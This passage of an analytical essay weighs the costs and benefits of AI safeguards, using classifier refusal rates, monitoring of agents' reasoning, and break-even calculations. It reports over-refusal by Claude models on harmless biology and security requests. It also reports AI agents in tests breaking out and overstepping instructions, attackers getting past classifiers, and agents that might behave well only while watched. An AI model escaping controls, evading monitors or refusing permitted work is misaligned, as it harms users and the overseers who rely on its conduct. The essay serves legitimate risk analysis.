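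In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) says that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. It also says that its current monitoring, which checks the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident.

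According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic reported similar escapes by its own agents, and METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### What caution has cost so far

The best figures on the downsides of caution concern Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests to its Claude models and the models' answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that summarises developers' figures, reports that the first version, from 2025, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported that a new version flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. *Exstill* puts Anthropic's estimate of the new version's computing overhead at about 1%.

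Most of the saving in computation came from checking some exchanges more closely than others. A first check covers all the traffic and takes very little computation, because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Only suspicious exchanges then go to a classifier that takes more computation. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because it doesn't refuse anyone.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but if only one request in 100,000 came from an attacker, the system would still refuse about 50 harmless requests for each attack. The refusals also fall unevenly. *BioFirewall* (2026), an outside study published in August, asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins. They often refused to engage at all:

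| Model | Harmless sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences, which means much of Sonnet 5's caution added little protection. Biologists using Sonnet 5 would run into these unnecessary refusals much more often than the average user, whose requests rarely come near a dangerous subject.

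The same conflict arises in computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tests how models from 2024 treat defenders, using 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending live systems in a competition. It counts polite deflections as refusals, which makes sense because neither helps a defender under attack.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that, in cyber tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. In July it reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic said its classifiers would trigger 85% less often, and on one benchmark the rate fell from 42% to 5%.

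In September Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable Claude Fable 5.1, accepting that it would block some harmless security work. Its classifiers still made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch.

The cost of delays is harder to estimate. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". *Exstill* notes that OpenAI also reports a significant computing cost for monitoring its Astra model whenever it uses tools. OpenAI didn't give a figure for either cost.

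### Running the break-even formula

The classifier figures allow a rough calculation for misuse. Suppose a company handles 100 million requests a month on computers that cost $10 million a month, each wrongly refused request costs a user $1, and a successful attack does $100 million of damage. The first classifiers would cost about $2.75 million a month, and the new ones about $150,000. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 artificial attacks, the first classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Suppose the new ones do equally well.

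By the break-even formula, the first version of the classifiers is worthwhile if the probability that a capable attacker makes one attempt that month is above 3.4%. For the second version, the threshold is 0.2%. Better engineering therefore strengthened the case for classifiers as much as an 18-fold rise in the estimated probability of an attempt would have.

The 4.4% success rate is an average over a fixed list of attacks, so it doesn't reflect what a persistent attacker could do. Someone who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 4.4% chance, would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues' tests with human attackers are a better guide. In more than 1,700 hours, no one found one method that worked on all eight test questions and got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

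Any estimate for agents that might search for weak points has to use invented inputs. Suppose strict isolation and monitoring cost a company $5 million a year for ten years. Suppose also that this protection always works, and that without it, agents that search cause an incident in the first year.

If the incident does $100 million of damage that the company can repair, the company can then adopt strict protection for the other nine years, which brings the total cost to $145 million. Strict protection from the start costs $50 million. The premium is therefore $50 million and the exposure is the $95 million difference, so the break-even probability is 50/(50 + 95), or 34%.

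Now suppose the harm is irreversible and costs $100 million in each of the ten years. The first year looks the same, but tightening protection afterwards doesn't help, so the total loss is $1,000 million. The exposure rises to $950 million and the break-even probability falls to 5%. A planner who expects to learn from the first incident can start with less protection only if tightening it afterwards can still prevent some of the loss.

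If strict protection works only with probability s, and the permanent loss without it is L, the break-even probability is 50/(s × L), with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Permanent loss | Protection always works | Works half the time | Works one time in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 million | 5% | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| $10,000 million | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| $1,000,000 million | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

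The last column matters for the worst-case view because partial protection may hardly ever work if a capable system will find any route left open. A planner who believes this should want either very thorough protection or none. Present agents are easier to stop, judging by OpenAI's hundredfold reduction.

When the possible loss is enormous and protection is cheap, as in the bottom row, the planner hardly needs to settle the dispute over probabilities. Someone who believes the chance of the loss is 0.1% and someone who believes it is 5% should both pay for protection that works half the time. Monitoring agents during tests is one such measure, and it resembles the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

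The dispute matters much more for expensive measures. Suppose a restriction on who may build or release powerful AI costs society 1,000 times as much, $50 billion, and the possible loss is $1 trillion. The break-even probability is then 5% if the restriction always works and 10% if it works half the time. Informed people disagree about whether the actual probability is above or below these thresholds. If the restriction also makes other dangers worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the threshold is higher, or no probability justifies the measure.

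A planner can't avoid this problem by assuming a larger loss. If the loss is large enough, the formula justifies any measure that might work, however unlikely the threat. Harsanyi found this fault in maximin, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticize calculations with infinite losses on similar grounds.

### Inputs without measurements

Nobody has measured the probability that training will produce a system that works against its developers, and estimates such as Carlsmith's are personal judgements. Estimates of the loss from such a system are also guesses. Stix and colleagues rate published scenarios by how many people each would affect and how hard each would be to stop, which helps planners compare scenarios but gives no probabilities.

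The number of people trying to misuse AI is also unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about what attackers do with it. Developers count the harmless requests they refuse, but not the harm to the people who made those requests, such as a defender who fails to fix a weakness in time. OpenAI has not published the cost of its training pause or an estimate of the damage at Hugging Face.

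Developers could roughly estimate how well each safeguard works against current agents by running the same tasks with and without it and counting how often the agents overstep their instructions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. These records would not reveal an agent that behaves well only while someone is watching.
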